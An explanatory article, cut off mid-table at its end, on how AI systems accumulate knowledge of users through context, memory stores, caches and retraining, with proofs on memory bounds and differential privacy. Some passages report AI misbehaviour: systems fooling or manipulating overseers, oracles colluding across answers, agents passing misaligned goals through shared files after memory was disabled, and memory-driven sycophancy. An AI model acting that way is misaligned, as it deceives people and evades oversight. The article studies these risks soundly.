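# Stateless episodes, memory limits and retraining on user data: what stops an AI system from accumulating knowledge of its users

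## What it means for an AI system to forget between queries

Most AI assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one request to the next. Its operator, the company or person who runs it, could therefore wipe the system after every query, so that it starts each one with no record of the user. The system might still learn about its users, because every query carries a little information about the person who wrote it. That information can survive the wipe in saved notes, in the operator's logs, in caches that speed up the service, or in a later model that the operator trains on old conversations.

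The *solver* is the AI system that answers queries, considered apart from its operator. An *episode* is one run of the solver, which starts with an empty context and ends when the operator discards that context. *Persistent state* is anything that outlives an episode and can affect a later one. A component is *stateless* if none of its persistent state depends on earlier queries. *Leakage* is what a query, or how the user treats the answer, reveals about the user beyond what the task needs. Leaks *compound* when someone combines them across queries into more usable knowledge.

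### Why keep a solver ignorant of people

Privacy is the familiar reason for making an AI system forget its users between queries, but AI safety research offers another. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) imagined engineers using a very capable AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. The engineers first try it on made-up city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should trust these designs depends on how much the system knows about people. The engineers can test the designs only with their own judgement, and a system with a good model of human judgement can pass that test with a design that is good or one that merely looks good. If the system knows a lot about transit but little about people, a design that looks good is better evidence that it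 is good.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a need for independent audits, and compare it to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows. Even if the system knows nothing about people, engineers who reject bad designs and then debug the system will, over many rounds, select for designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker. They also point out that hiding activity from people, or manipulating them, is much easier with a good psychological model of them.

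Their argument concerns models of people in general, and wiping a language model's memory after each query doesn't remove those, because the model learned a great deal about human psychology from its training text. Wiping can only withhold knowledge of particular people, such as what a given reviewer tends to overlook, so the argument applies only partly to resets.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge of particular users also makes models more sycophantic. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from 38 users to measure how readily models gave those users overly affirmative answers. This context tended to make models more agreeable, and the largest increases were associated with memory profiles of the user (45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some models also became more sycophantic with synthetic context that came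 from no real user, so knowledge of the person cannot explain the whole effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems across five models and found that models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that reread the old chat. Much of the harm came from the step that selects what to remember.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised the main objection in a public conversation with Garrabrant. People can oversee an AI system's reasoning as well as its results, and Shah thinks this could make systems much safer. But a system that receives feedback on how it reasons will learn about the people who give the feedback, so keeping it ignorant of them means giving up that oversight. Shah also doubts that a system without any model of people could do many useful tasks, although he favours steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.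 Garrabrant answered that overseers may be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, whereas telling honest modelling of people from manipulation could be hopeless. Shah and Garrabrant differed mostly in how much they expected from oversight.

The objection is weaker against resets than against keeping a system ignorant of people in general, because an operator can inspect and correct a solver's reasoning during an episode and reset the solver afterwards. The conflict returns once those corrections become training data.

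### Where a language model holds information

A model's *weights*, the many gigabytes of numbers that training produces, stay fixed while the model is in use. Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, quotes an Anthropic engineer who describes the company's Claude model as a static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load but never change.

The *context window* is the text that a model can read at once. It contains everything the model knows about the current episode. According to Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the context windows of the company's flagship models can hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

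A model generates one token at a time, using all the earlier tokens each time. For every token, it computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value. It compares the newest token with all the keys, and the more closely a key matches, the more its value contributes to the next prediction. Later text never changes the keys and values of earlier text, so a server can store them in a *KV cache* instead of computing them again, as the software company Hugging Face explains in *Caching*. Separate requests normally start with an empty cache, but the machine-learning writer Raschka notes that serving systems can reuse one when a new request opens with exactly the same text. A cache that the operator keeps for this purpose after a request ends is a *prompt cache*, and it is persistent state even though the model's weights have not changed.

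The weights change only through more training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to copy answers supplied by someone else and begins, in the words of Anthropic's *Glossary*, "mimicking the patterns and characteristics" of the new data. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is often based on people's rankings of two or more texts, so training pushes the model towards outputs like the ones they preferred. Both methods can move what users wrote, or how they rated an answer, into the weights, where clearing the context does not remove it. Human rankings also come close to Kumar and Garrabrant's original worry, because they record what looks good to people.

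Willison compares a language model to a stateless function call that takes in text and returns a prediction of the next word. A chatbot can still follow a conversation because the product around the model resends the whole conversation with every new message. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes this resending as the default. In an optional beta feature, Anthropic stores the conversation instead, lets it expire five minutes after the last request and deletes it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is independent and stateless, but it recommends an interface that does keep state. That interface saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and it keeps conversation objects without that limit. Even when OpenAI's servers supply the earlier turns, the company bills them as input each time because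 the model has to process them again.

An episode can therefore span a conversation of fifty calls, and it ends when the product stops resending the text. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Anthropic's app has Claude summarise it and replaces the original with the summary, so the episode continues without some of the details.

### Four routes by which knowledge accumulates

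An AI system can accumulate knowledge of a user most directly within a single episode. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in one conversation, to tidy up a job application, explain a blood test and give directions from home to a clinic. By the third request, the context holds the person's occupation, medical condition and neighbourhood. Erasing the chatbot's memory between conversations does not prevent this.

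Knowledge can also build up *across one user's sessions* through a *memory store*, a database or set of files outside the weights that holds notes from past sessions. In the example from Anthropic's tutorial, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. When the user opens a new conversation on Thursday, the product inserts the note into the context before the user's first message. The weights are the same on both days. Commercial assistants now offer this feature, but switching it off may not be enough to stop information from carrying over. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Men and colleagues on agents whose instructions contained misaligned goals. Some agents passed those goals on to later agents through shared files after the researchers had disabled the memory interface. A file can carry facts about a user as easily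 as it carries goals.

Storing information about a user can lead an AI system to gather more. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, which the same survey describes, agents repeated or presupposed personal attributes of the user, and the user's replies then reinforced the stored profile.

The survey's example of disclosure *across users* is MemLeak, a 2026 study in which Mudgal and colleagues traced disclosures to pooled retrieval, where the system searched a common store and returned other users' entries. Other designs share memory on purpose. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), reuses experience from one person's tasks in another's and separates that experience from personal preferences. Its designers call for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing before deployment.

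The slowest route is across *model generations*, where a generation is one trained version of the weights, in service until a retrained version replaces it. Suppose a provider clears the model's memory after every episode but logs the conversations and fine-tunes its next model on them. Neither model keeps anything between queries while in service, but knowledge of the users still passes from the first to the second. Willison wrote in 2024 that many providers' terms let them use conversations to improve their models, often by default. He doubted that they train on raw chats, since they do not want low-quality or private text in their models, but he also found them too secretive for outsiders to be sure.

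### Who gains the knowledge

The solver, the operator and other users can all learn something from the same query, and a safeguard against one of them may not stop the others. For example, while a response is saved in OpenAI's 30-day store, the company holds it, but the model has no access to it until someone puts it back into a context. A security breach could also expose the response to strangers.

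*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives examples of people who might exploit what an agent remembers. One member of a household could spy on another through a robot's memories, a company could gather commercially valuable facts about its customers, and a government could search for forbidden political organising. In each case the harm comes from someone's access to the memories, regardless of how the agent itself uses them.

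For Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose, it is the solver that must forget. The operator can keep a log without harming that purpose, as long as the log never returns to the solver's context or trains its successor, and the log may help. DeChant wants such records for monitoring, and argues that an agent's own past is the easiest kind of information to keep from it, because an agent with internet access can look up facts about the world but its own history is not public. For a user who cares about privacy, wiping the solver's memory offers little reassurance if the operator keeps everything.

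### Counting the leak in bits

Information theory can measure how facts about a person compound. Learning a fact that is true of a fraction *p* of all people gives −log₂ *p* bits of information about who someone is, and each bit halves the number of candidates. The digital-rights group EFF calculates that a birthday gives 8.51 bits and a star sign 3.58. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. The base-2 logarithm of 8.2 billion is 32.9, so about 33 bits single out one person on Earth.

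Now suppose that each query leaks 2 bits, and that the leaks are independent of one another. A solver that the operator resets after every query never holds more than 2 bits, which leave about two billion candidates, however many queries the person sends. (The general bound behind this has a proof.) For a solver that keeps everything, the candidates run out quickly:

| Queries kept | Bits held | People who still fit |
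|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.05 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 8 million |
| 10 | 20 | 7,800 |
| 16 | 32 | about 2 |
| 17 | 34 | 1 |

It takes fewer queries to single out one person in a smaller group. Ten bits are enough to identify one employee in a company of a thousand, and the solver has ten bits after five queries.

At this rate of leakage, 17 queries is the minimum, because that number assumes each query reveals independent facts. Facts that overlap add less than their separate values. Someone who already knows a birthday learns nothing from the star sign, and EFF calculates that someone who knows only that the birthday falls in December learns 1.63 bits from "Capricorn" instead of 3.58. One person's queries usually overlap a good deal, so the real number would be higher. The solver must also be able to tell that the queries came from the same person. An account name shows this, and without one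 the prose may be enough, since *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* lists writing style among the kinds of data from which researchers have re-identified people.

The analysis so far treats the leak as equal for everyone, but an average can hide a much larger leak about one person. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis*, a post on a blog about web privacy, gives an example of 100 people, with 99 in one group and one person alone in another. Revealing which group someone belongs to leaks 0.08 bits on average, but it leaks 6.64 bits about the person who is alone, which is enough to identify them.

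## Proofs about resets and small memories

If a solver keeps no information between queries, earlier queries cannot affect its later answers. A short proof extends this result to solvers that keep a little information, by limiting how much their answers can reveal about earlier queries. Several of the proof's assumptions do not hold for ordinary AI products.

### What an answer can reveal about earlier queries

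Let H be the history of earlier queries, S the state that the solver carries over from them, Q the next query and O the answer. S holds at most b bits. The *entropy* of a quantity is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, and I(X;Y|Z) is the same reduction for someone who already knows Z.

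Suppose the solver computes O from Q, S and fresh random numbers that are independent of the past. With Q fixed, the history can influence the answer only through the state. The proof then takes three steps:

1. If A influences C only through B, then C reveals no more about A than it reveals about B. This is the *data processing inequality*, on which Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) build in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. Here it gives I(H;O|Q) ≤ I(S;O|Q).
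2. The answer cannot reveal more about the state than the state contains, so I(S;O|Q) is at most the entropy of S.
3. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, so its entropy is at most b.

Therefore, I(H;O|Q) ≤ entropy of S ≤ b. If the operator resets the solver completely, b is zero, and someone who knows Q learns nothing about earlier queries from the answer. This is true however capable the solver is, because the proof doesn't depend on any limit on computing power.

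A small b above zero protects people less than it may seem to, because a few well-chosen bits can identify someone, and even one bit can do harm. Suppose the state is a single flag that switches on if a particular user ever mentions having a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The flag's entropy is only about 0.011 bits because it is almost always off, but when it is on, it reveals about 10 bits of information about that user's health.

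### Where history gets around the reset

The query itself can contain history. A chat product puts history into Q when it resends the whole conversation with each message, and a user does the same by pasting in an old transcript. For an observer who does not know Q in advance, the limit becomes I(H;O) ≤ I(H;Q) + b, where I(H;Q) can be as large as the transcript. An account name or a recognisable writing style reveals little about earlier queries by itself, but anyone with records of those queries can use it to look them up.

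History can also be stored outside the solver. If a solver writes a file on Monday and reads it on Wednesday, the file is part of its state, even if the operator wiped everything else on Tuesday. The same is true of a web page or calendar entry that the solver can edit. This is how the agents with a disabled memory interface, described in the previous section, could still pass goals to later agents.

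S must therefore include every channel from past to future, such as caches, memory stores and the stored seed of a random number generator. It must also include the solver's standing instructions if staff rewrite them after reading users' conversations. A log that nobody feeds back to the solver is outside S, and the bound doesn't limit what the operator learns from it.

The weights belong in S whenever the operator retrains them on user data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) points out that a model cannot memorize more than its total capacity, so b is still finite. But a one-gigabyte file can hold eight billion bits, and a limit that size is too high to protect users. A useful limit would require measuring how much a round of training actually stores.

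### What the solver holds and what passes through it

The bound limits how much the solver holds at one time, but not the total that passes through it over many queries. For example, an assistant with a ten-bit notepad could replace the contents after each query with a new fact about the user, then reveal that fact in its next answer. After 1,000 queries, up to 10,000 bits would have passed through the notepad. The assistant would still hold at most ten of them, but anyone who had saved its answers would have them all.

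The small notepad guarantees a limit on what the assistant can later reveal about any fixed period. For example, all the answers given after midnight on a given day, however many there are, can together reveal at most ten bits about what users asked before midnight, provided that later queries do not bring it up again. This is because everything the assistant retained from that period had to fit on the notepad at midnight. The total amount revealed over time keeps growing only because users keep supplying new facts.

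No information can flow by this route if the system has no state. But even a one-bit state can pass on a bit with every answer, and someone who collects 33 well-chosen bits can identify a person.

### When a small memory prevents learning

In *parity learning*, a learner with a small memory can need exponentially more samples than one with a large memory. The learner has to find a secret string of n bits. Each sample consists of a random selection of positions in the string and whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. A learner that stores about n samples can solve them together as a system of equations, which takes memory on the order of n² bits. A learner with little more than n bits of memory can try every possible string in turn, but this takes exponentially many samples.

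Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that there is no good compromise between these methods. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many samples to find a secret of n bits. For a 1,000-bit secret, the threshold is 40,000 bits, forty times the length of the secret.

A learner cannot go back to a sample it did not store, and each new sample concerns a different random selection of positions. Raz first considers learners whose memory is a list of known equations about the secret. For such a learner to reach any particular well-informed state, the random samples must match that state's equations many times, and each match is exponentially unlikely. A small memory has too few possible states to make up for these odds. The hard part of the proof is showing that any other kind of memory behaves much like a list of equations.

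Raz turns the theorem into an encryption scheme. Two people share the secret string and use the odd-or-even results to encrypt their messages one bit at a time. An eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory cannot work out the secret, even with unlimited computing power and a very long series of exchanges to watch.

The theorem covers learners that see each sample once. An operator who keeps logs could let a solver read them again, and less is known about that case. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), Garg, Raz and Tal showed that a learner allowed two passes, with memory well below n^1.5 bits, still needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the square root of n. This bound is weaker than Raz's.

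Raz's theorem does not apply to most facts about people, though. In parity learning, a single sample is nearly useless without the others. A query such as "find me a dentist in Leeds" reveals a usable fact immediately, and a solver can store it in a few bytes. A small memory may stop a solver from working out something spread thinly over thousands of queries, but it won't stop the solver from remembering where someone lives.

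### When accurate learning requires a large memory

Other proofs instead start with a required accuracy and derive how much a learner must store to reach it. In one task from *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020), the learner sorts strings of d bits into groups. Each group has fixed values in a few positions and random values in the rest. If the learner has seen only one example from a group, it cannot tell which positions are fixed, so it has to store nearly all of the example's bits.

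They proved that, for some tasks of this kind, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of its training data, much of it irrelevant noise. If there are as many groups as examples, about 37% of the examples will be the only ones from their group, and the learner has to memorize these. In experiments on artificial data, an attacker who could only query a trained model recovered on average over 97% of the bits in such examples.

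In data about people, a unique example is likely to come from someone unusual, such as the only patient with a rare combination of illnesses. If an operator limited what a model can store, the model would therefore lose accuracy first on the people whose data is most sensitive. The proofs assume that the groups are independent of one another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language, but they expect weaker results to hold without it.

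A learner may also need far more memory while it is learning than its finished model takes up. In *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* (2022), Brown, Bun and Smith studied a learner that sees a stream of examples from multiple groups, each example only once. With 100 groups and examples that are 1,000-bit strings, a finished model that stores one important position per group needs about 1,000 bits. If examples are scarce, the learner needs on the order of 100,000 bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, because it must hold details whose relevance becomes clear only later.

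Here, unlike in parity learning, a learner can make up for less memory with a reasonable amount of extra data. Ten times as many examples reduce the memory it needs by a factor of about ten. The learner can watch a few positions at a time and move on once it has ruled them out. A solver with a small memory takes longer on problems like this, but will still solve them with enough queries.

More examples also reduce how much the finished model has to memorize. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu showed that the reduction depends heavily on the problem. When each group is a cloud of points around a centre, having five examples of a group instead of one cuts the requirement to roughly a fifth. In Brown and colleagues' bit-string problem, five examples cut it to around a thousandth of the string's length. A model that learns from many similar users therefore has less need to memorize any one of them, but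 this does little for a user who resembles nobody else.

### Making a seized memory harmless

A small state can still expose someone. Many programs that summarise long streams of data save memory by keeping a random sample of the entries, and whoever seizes the sample learns exactly who is in it. *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) proposed a safeguard for the contents of the state, partly in response to a case from professional baseball. Investigators in a criminal inquiry had used urine samples from a statistical study of drug use, breaching the privacy of 104 players who had tested positive.

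An algorithm is *pan-private* if its internal state and outputs would look almost the same whether or not any one person's data had been in the stream. The probability of any result can change by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The guarantee covers everything a person contributed, however often they appear. The basic form assumes that an intruder sees the state once.

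One of their algorithms estimates what share of a population has used a service. It keeps one bit for each person in a random sample and first sets each bit by tossing a fair coin. Whenever a person uses the service, the algorithm sets that person's bit again with a slightly biased coin. With ε at 0.4, the biased coin gives a one 60% of the time. The odds are the same whether someone has used the service once or a hundred times, so the bit does not reveal how often they used it.

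An intruder who finds a one beside someone's name learns little. If the intruder previously put the chance that this person had used the service at 50%, it should now be about 55%. The small bias can be measured across many people. If 5,400 of 10,000 bits are ones, about 40% of the people have used the service, since that share of users would raise the expected number of ones from 5,000 to 5,400. The algorithm also adds some noise to this final estimate.

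The protection fails if the intruder can return, because an intruder who looks just before and just after an update could see what one person's visit changed. Dwork and colleagues proved that no algorithm with a finite memory can both give useful estimates of this kind and stay pan-private against even two unannounced intrusions.

A shared computer in a public library routinely faces repeated intrusions, because each user can inspect what the last one left behind. Feldman, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics*, studied how a company could count the devices on which some event, such as a crash, had occurred. If the privacy guarantee has to hold against an intruder with unlimited computing power, the error in the count grows with the square root of the number of time steps, so 100 steps make it about ten times larger. Encryption avoids this added error.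 The device encrypts its state and scrambles the encrypted text again at every step, so an intruder cannot tell whether the event has occurred. Only the server side has the key, so users must trust it not to work with the intruder.

An algorithm that keeps no state between batches of data avoids the problem. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) describes one that estimates an average from large batches drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. It is pan-private against any number of intrusions because an intruder who arrives between batches finds no stored state.

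Pan-privacy would suit an AI service that counts how many users ask about a topic. It cannot protect a note that a user is allergic to penicillin, because the note is useful only if it depends on that user. The definition also treats reading a piece of data and updating the state as a single step that no intruder can interrupt. For a language model, that step is the whole episode, during which the context contains the user's words in full.

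### Oracles and services that start afresh

Researchers working on the safety of very capable AI have designed systems that work in separate episodes, though by this they do not always mean that the system forgets. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider how to keep an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions, from manipulating the people who read its answers. In one design, the operator shuts the oracle down without reward before reading the answer. On rare occasions, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system compares it with what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle therefore has nothing to gain from an answer that influences its readers.

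Their other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers, and its reward must be *episodic*, meaning the oracle should maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might spread a harmful message over several answers that are each harmless. An oracle with episodic reward can still learn across episodes. To test the design with unread answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. It improved over many episodes because its weights kept what it had learned from earlier ones. An oracle could likewise retain information about all its users while maximizing only its next reward.

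A full reset helps with a problem that Armstrong and O'Rourke raise about using several oracles. Suppose an operator considers answers of up to five bits safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. The operator could ask two oracles for five bits each, but the oracles might collude on a harmful ten-bit message unless the operator can check and reward the first half before starting on the second. With b at zero, the second oracle has no access to the first one's answer unless the operator includes it in the query. But if both are copies of one model, they may follow the same plan from training without communicating. The bound restricts only what the history adds, and the person who reads both answers still receives all ten bits.

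In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes a "checkpoint/restart" policy that matches the zero-bit case more closely. The system begins every task from the same saved state, so what it learns from one task does not carry over to the next. He notes that this is also good engineering, since it makes behaviour consistent and faults easier to trace.

Drexler also allows a more relaxed policy, in which the system saves useful results such as theorems or circuit designs. In his example of an AI engineering service, a curator stores good designs in a catalogue for use in later tasks. Each component may start afresh, but the system as a whole has a state as large as the catalogue. Most designs would reveal little about the people who asked for them, although a wheelchair control built for one person's injury might reveal a good deal. Drexler suggests storing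 designs in a compact, general form so that they contain less information. He puts the user's language and preferences in a separate interface component that does no engineering. The engineering components could then work without information about the user, while the interface retains it. He warns that such techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because someone could combine limited components into a system without effective limits.

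*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) later described advanced AI as a collection of services. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Sotala (2020) defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation counts as a service, even at a superhuman level. These limits apply to each job but not to what happens between jobs. A translation service could finish every job in a second and still keep a glossary for each customer, which over the years could come to include the names of the customer's relatives, employer and doctors.

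## Proofs about repeated retraining on user data

When an operator retrains a model on its users' conversations, the size of the weights puts no useful limit on what the model can retain about those users. *Differential privacy* instead limits how much the weights can depend on any one person's data. Researchers can prove that a training method meets this limit, but a proof for one model does not cover the series of models that an operator releases over the years.

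### The guarantee for one model

Let M be a training method that takes in a dataset and uses random noise to produce a model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular person's data. M is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Leaving a person's data out changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, the same factor as in pan-privacy, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, and someone who thought it 50% likely that the person's data were in the training set could become at most about 52.5% sure by studying the model. δ is roughly the chance that this protection fails, so designers make it tiny, for example one in a million. The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model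 without going back to the data, including every answer it gives.

Some guarantees are weaker because D and D′ differ in only one record, such as a single conversation. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, warn that such *record-level* protection may fail for models trained on people's emails or text messages, because one person's messages have so much in common. Suppose a user mentions having diabetes in 200 conversations. Removing any one would hardly change the model, even if the model has learned about the diabetes, because 199 remain. *User-level* protection limits how much the model could change if all 200 were removed.

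A record-level guarantee gives a group of records some protection, but the protection weakens quickly as the group grows. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule by which a guarantee of ε for one record becomes 200ε for 200 records. If ε is 0.1, the guarantee for the group is 20, which allows those records to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

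### Adding up a year of releases

Noise that hides a person in one release can fail to hide them over many. Suppose an operator publishes the number of users with diabetes every day for a year, adding fresh noise each time. If the true number stays the same, anyone can average the 365 published figures and reduce the noise by a factor of about 19, the square root of 365. An observer can do something similar with successive models, since each is a new noisy result that depends partly on the same people.

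Now suppose that one person's data enter a new model every day for a year, and that each release has an ε of 0.1 for everything the person contributed to it. The simplest rule adds the costs, which gives 365 × 0.1 = 36.5. A more careful rule, the *advanced composition theorem*, accepts a small added δ in return for a lower total. For k releases, the total is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

Each release may push an observer's belief towards the truth or away from it, and these random pushes partly cancel. The first term accounts for what remains after they cancel, and it grows only with the square root of k. The second term accounts for a slow, steady drift towards the truth. With an added δ of one in a million, the two terms are 10.04 and 3.84, so the total is about 13.9. The theorem improves on simple addition only from about the 35th release.

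Even 13.9 is a very weak guarantee, because it would allow an observer who started out 50% sure to become 99.9999% sure. These totals are upper limits. The actual leak may be much smaller, so researchers also run extraction attacks on trained models. To keep the year's guaranteed total at 1, the operator would have to reduce ε to about 0.0096 per release, which takes roughly ten times as much noise.

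Users of one model write some of the training data for the next, and an attacker among them can choose what to write after seeing the first model's answers. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) gives an artificial example of how this can break a privacy guarantee. A system publishes a random number, then publishes its entire dataset if the next query matches that number. An attacker who fixes all queries in advance will almost certainly miss, while one who reads the number first will succeed every time. The paper proves that the usual rules for adding up privacy losses still hold against attackers who react to earlier answers, provided that the operator fixes ε and δ for each release in advance. An operator who raises ε because the last model was poor needs a different rule.

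### Continual release and the binary tree

In *continual release*, a single guarantee covers the entire series of outputs. Unlike pan-privacy, it applies to what the system publishes rather than what an intruder finds in its memory. The best-known method is the *binary tree mechanism*, which two teams introduced in 2010. *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (George, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) describes it.

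Suppose again that the operator publishes a running total every day. The operator groups the days into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to each block's sum rather than to each total. Every published total adds up a few of these noisy sums. The total for day 365, for instance, uses blocks of 256, 64, 32, 8, 4 and 1 days.

A record from the first day enters only nine partial sums, for the blocks that end on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256. If the operator builds the tree for 512 days, the next power of two after 365, a record can enter at most ten. At 0.1 for each partial sum, the record's total privacy loss over the year is at most 1, instead of 36.5. Doubling the number of releases adds one partial sum, so the privacy loss grows with the logarithm of time.

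The tree also makes the published totals more accurate. If the year's total ε is 1, fresh noise on every figure would typically put each one off by about 516 people, while the tree's typical error is at most 40. But for some tasks, such as tracking which of many medical conditions is the most common, Jain and colleagues proved that answering after every new record, instead of once at the end, can multiply the error by about the cube root of the number of records.

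The tree does not adequately protect someone who contributes a record every day for a year. It limits how many times each record is used, but each of the 365 records can still increase the person's privacy loss by up to 1, so the limit for the person is 365. George and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging each user's records and cutting off extreme averages. The noise then grows with the square root of the number of records per user, so 365 records require about 19 times as much noise as one. The method is accurate only if enough different people have contributed, and it withholds new estimates until they have. Its accuracy also depends on the records being independent samples from one distribution, which one person's conversations are not.

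### From running totals to model weights

Training a model also produces a running total. At each step, the training program calculates a small change to the weights to make the model fit the latest data better. The current weights are the starting weights plus all the changes so far. Private training limits the size of the change that any one example or user can cause, and then adds noise. The standard method, DP-SGD, adds independent noise at each step, so the noise builds up in the weights.

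*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DP-FTRL, which puts the changes into a binary tree and sets the weights from the noisy running total. *Matrix mechanisms* extend the idea by letting designers choose how the noise at each step cancels earlier noise. In the simplest version that Pillutla and colleagues describe, the program adds new noise at each step and subtracts a fraction λ of the previous step's noise.

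For example, suppose λ is 0.9 and training takes 100 steps. If the typical size of the noise at each step is 1, independent noise would build up to 10, and the cancellation reduces this to about 1.4. But correlated noise hides each change less well, so the program must scale all of it up by a factor of 1/√(1 − λ²), or about 2.3. The final noise is about 3.2, roughly a third of what independent noise would leave for the same privacy.

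The guarantee covers every intermediate version of the weights, so an operator can release all of them. Google has put models trained this way into production. The simplest proof assumes that each user's data enter only one training step. If someone's data enter again, even as a different conversation, the proof must include that person's combined effect on all the steps.

In *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy*, Kalinin, Najar and colleagues (2026) studied returning users in the simpler task of tracking an average. Each user may contribute up to k times, with a minimum gap between contributions. Their method's error grows roughly with the square root of k, so four times as many contributions roughly double it. They argue that without such limits, one user could affect the result too much for the estimate to be usefully accurate.

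### A constant cost over unlimited releases

*Continual and Sliding Window Release for Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Watson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that keeps each record's total privacy loss below a constant, however many models the operator releases. The method relies on the fact that, for some kinds of model, doubling the dataset halves one record's influence, so the same amount of noise hides the record twice as well.

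The method first trains a model on one block of data, with a privacy loss of ε/2 for each record. It then retrains on a dataset twice as large that includes those records, adding a loss of ε/4, and later on one four times as large, adding ε/8. The sum ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … never exceeds ε. Full retrainings become rarer as the data grow, and between them the method makes smaller updates from recent records, keeping the result close to the existing model. These updates follow a similar schedule, and the total privacy loss for each record from both parts is at most 2ε.

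The proof requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, meaning that the model's error, plotted against its weights, forms a bowl with one lowest point. This holds for some simple classifiers but not for language models. Watson and colleagues' limit on the added error grows in proportion to 1/ε and at least in proportion to the number of weights, so it would be too large to be useful for a model with billions of weights. They tested small classifiers on handwritten digits and the titles of scientific papers, and with ε at 1, a version that uses only recent data was as accurate as training without noise. The guarantee also covers only one record, so a person with 365 records could still have a total privacy loss of 365ε.

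### Hiding whether someone took part

Most of these proofs compare two series of data that differ only at the position of one person's data. In a live system, removing a contribution can also move every later one forward by a place. If the operator trains on batches of 100 conversations, removing one conversation moves the first conversation of each later batch into the batch before it, which changes every later update.

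*Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by holding contributions back and releasing them in bins of random size, between U and 2U. Because the boundaries are random, the series of bins with the extra contribution can realign with the series without it, and at most two neighbouring bins differ. The operator then trains on the bins with one of the standard noisy methods. The guarantee covers all the released models and the timing of their release, even if users react to earlier models.

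This protection adds delay as well as noise. The bin size U is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, so halving ε doubles it. With ε at 0.1 and δ at one in a million, the formula gives about 138 contributions per bin, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. The proof requires δ above zero and fresh noise in every round. The guarantee covers each participation separately, so the privacy bound for a person who takes part k times is kε.

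Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) independently studied the same problem for running totals in *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation*. They proved that if a counter only adds noise unrelated to the data, as the binary tree does, its error must grow at least about as fast as the cube root of the length of the series. Their own counter also randomizes the timing of its updates, which brings the error back to roughly logarithmic growth. In a simulation with 10,000 time steps, an attacker who knew the usual pattern of the data tried to detect one extra event. To keep the attacker's guesses at 55% correct, two older counters needed about three and nine times as much error as the new one.

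### Caps, expiry and continued updating

An operator who retrains every day could follow one of three rules. The first caps each person's lifetime participation, here at ten training rounds. The second deletes data after 30 days and retrains each new model from a *clean base*, weights that have never depended on user data. The third keeps updating the same weights and uses each record once. With ε at 0.1 per person per round and simple addition, the guaranteed totals are:

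| Rule | Person who contributes once | Person who contributes daily for a year | Effect of year-old data on today's model |
|---|---|---|---|
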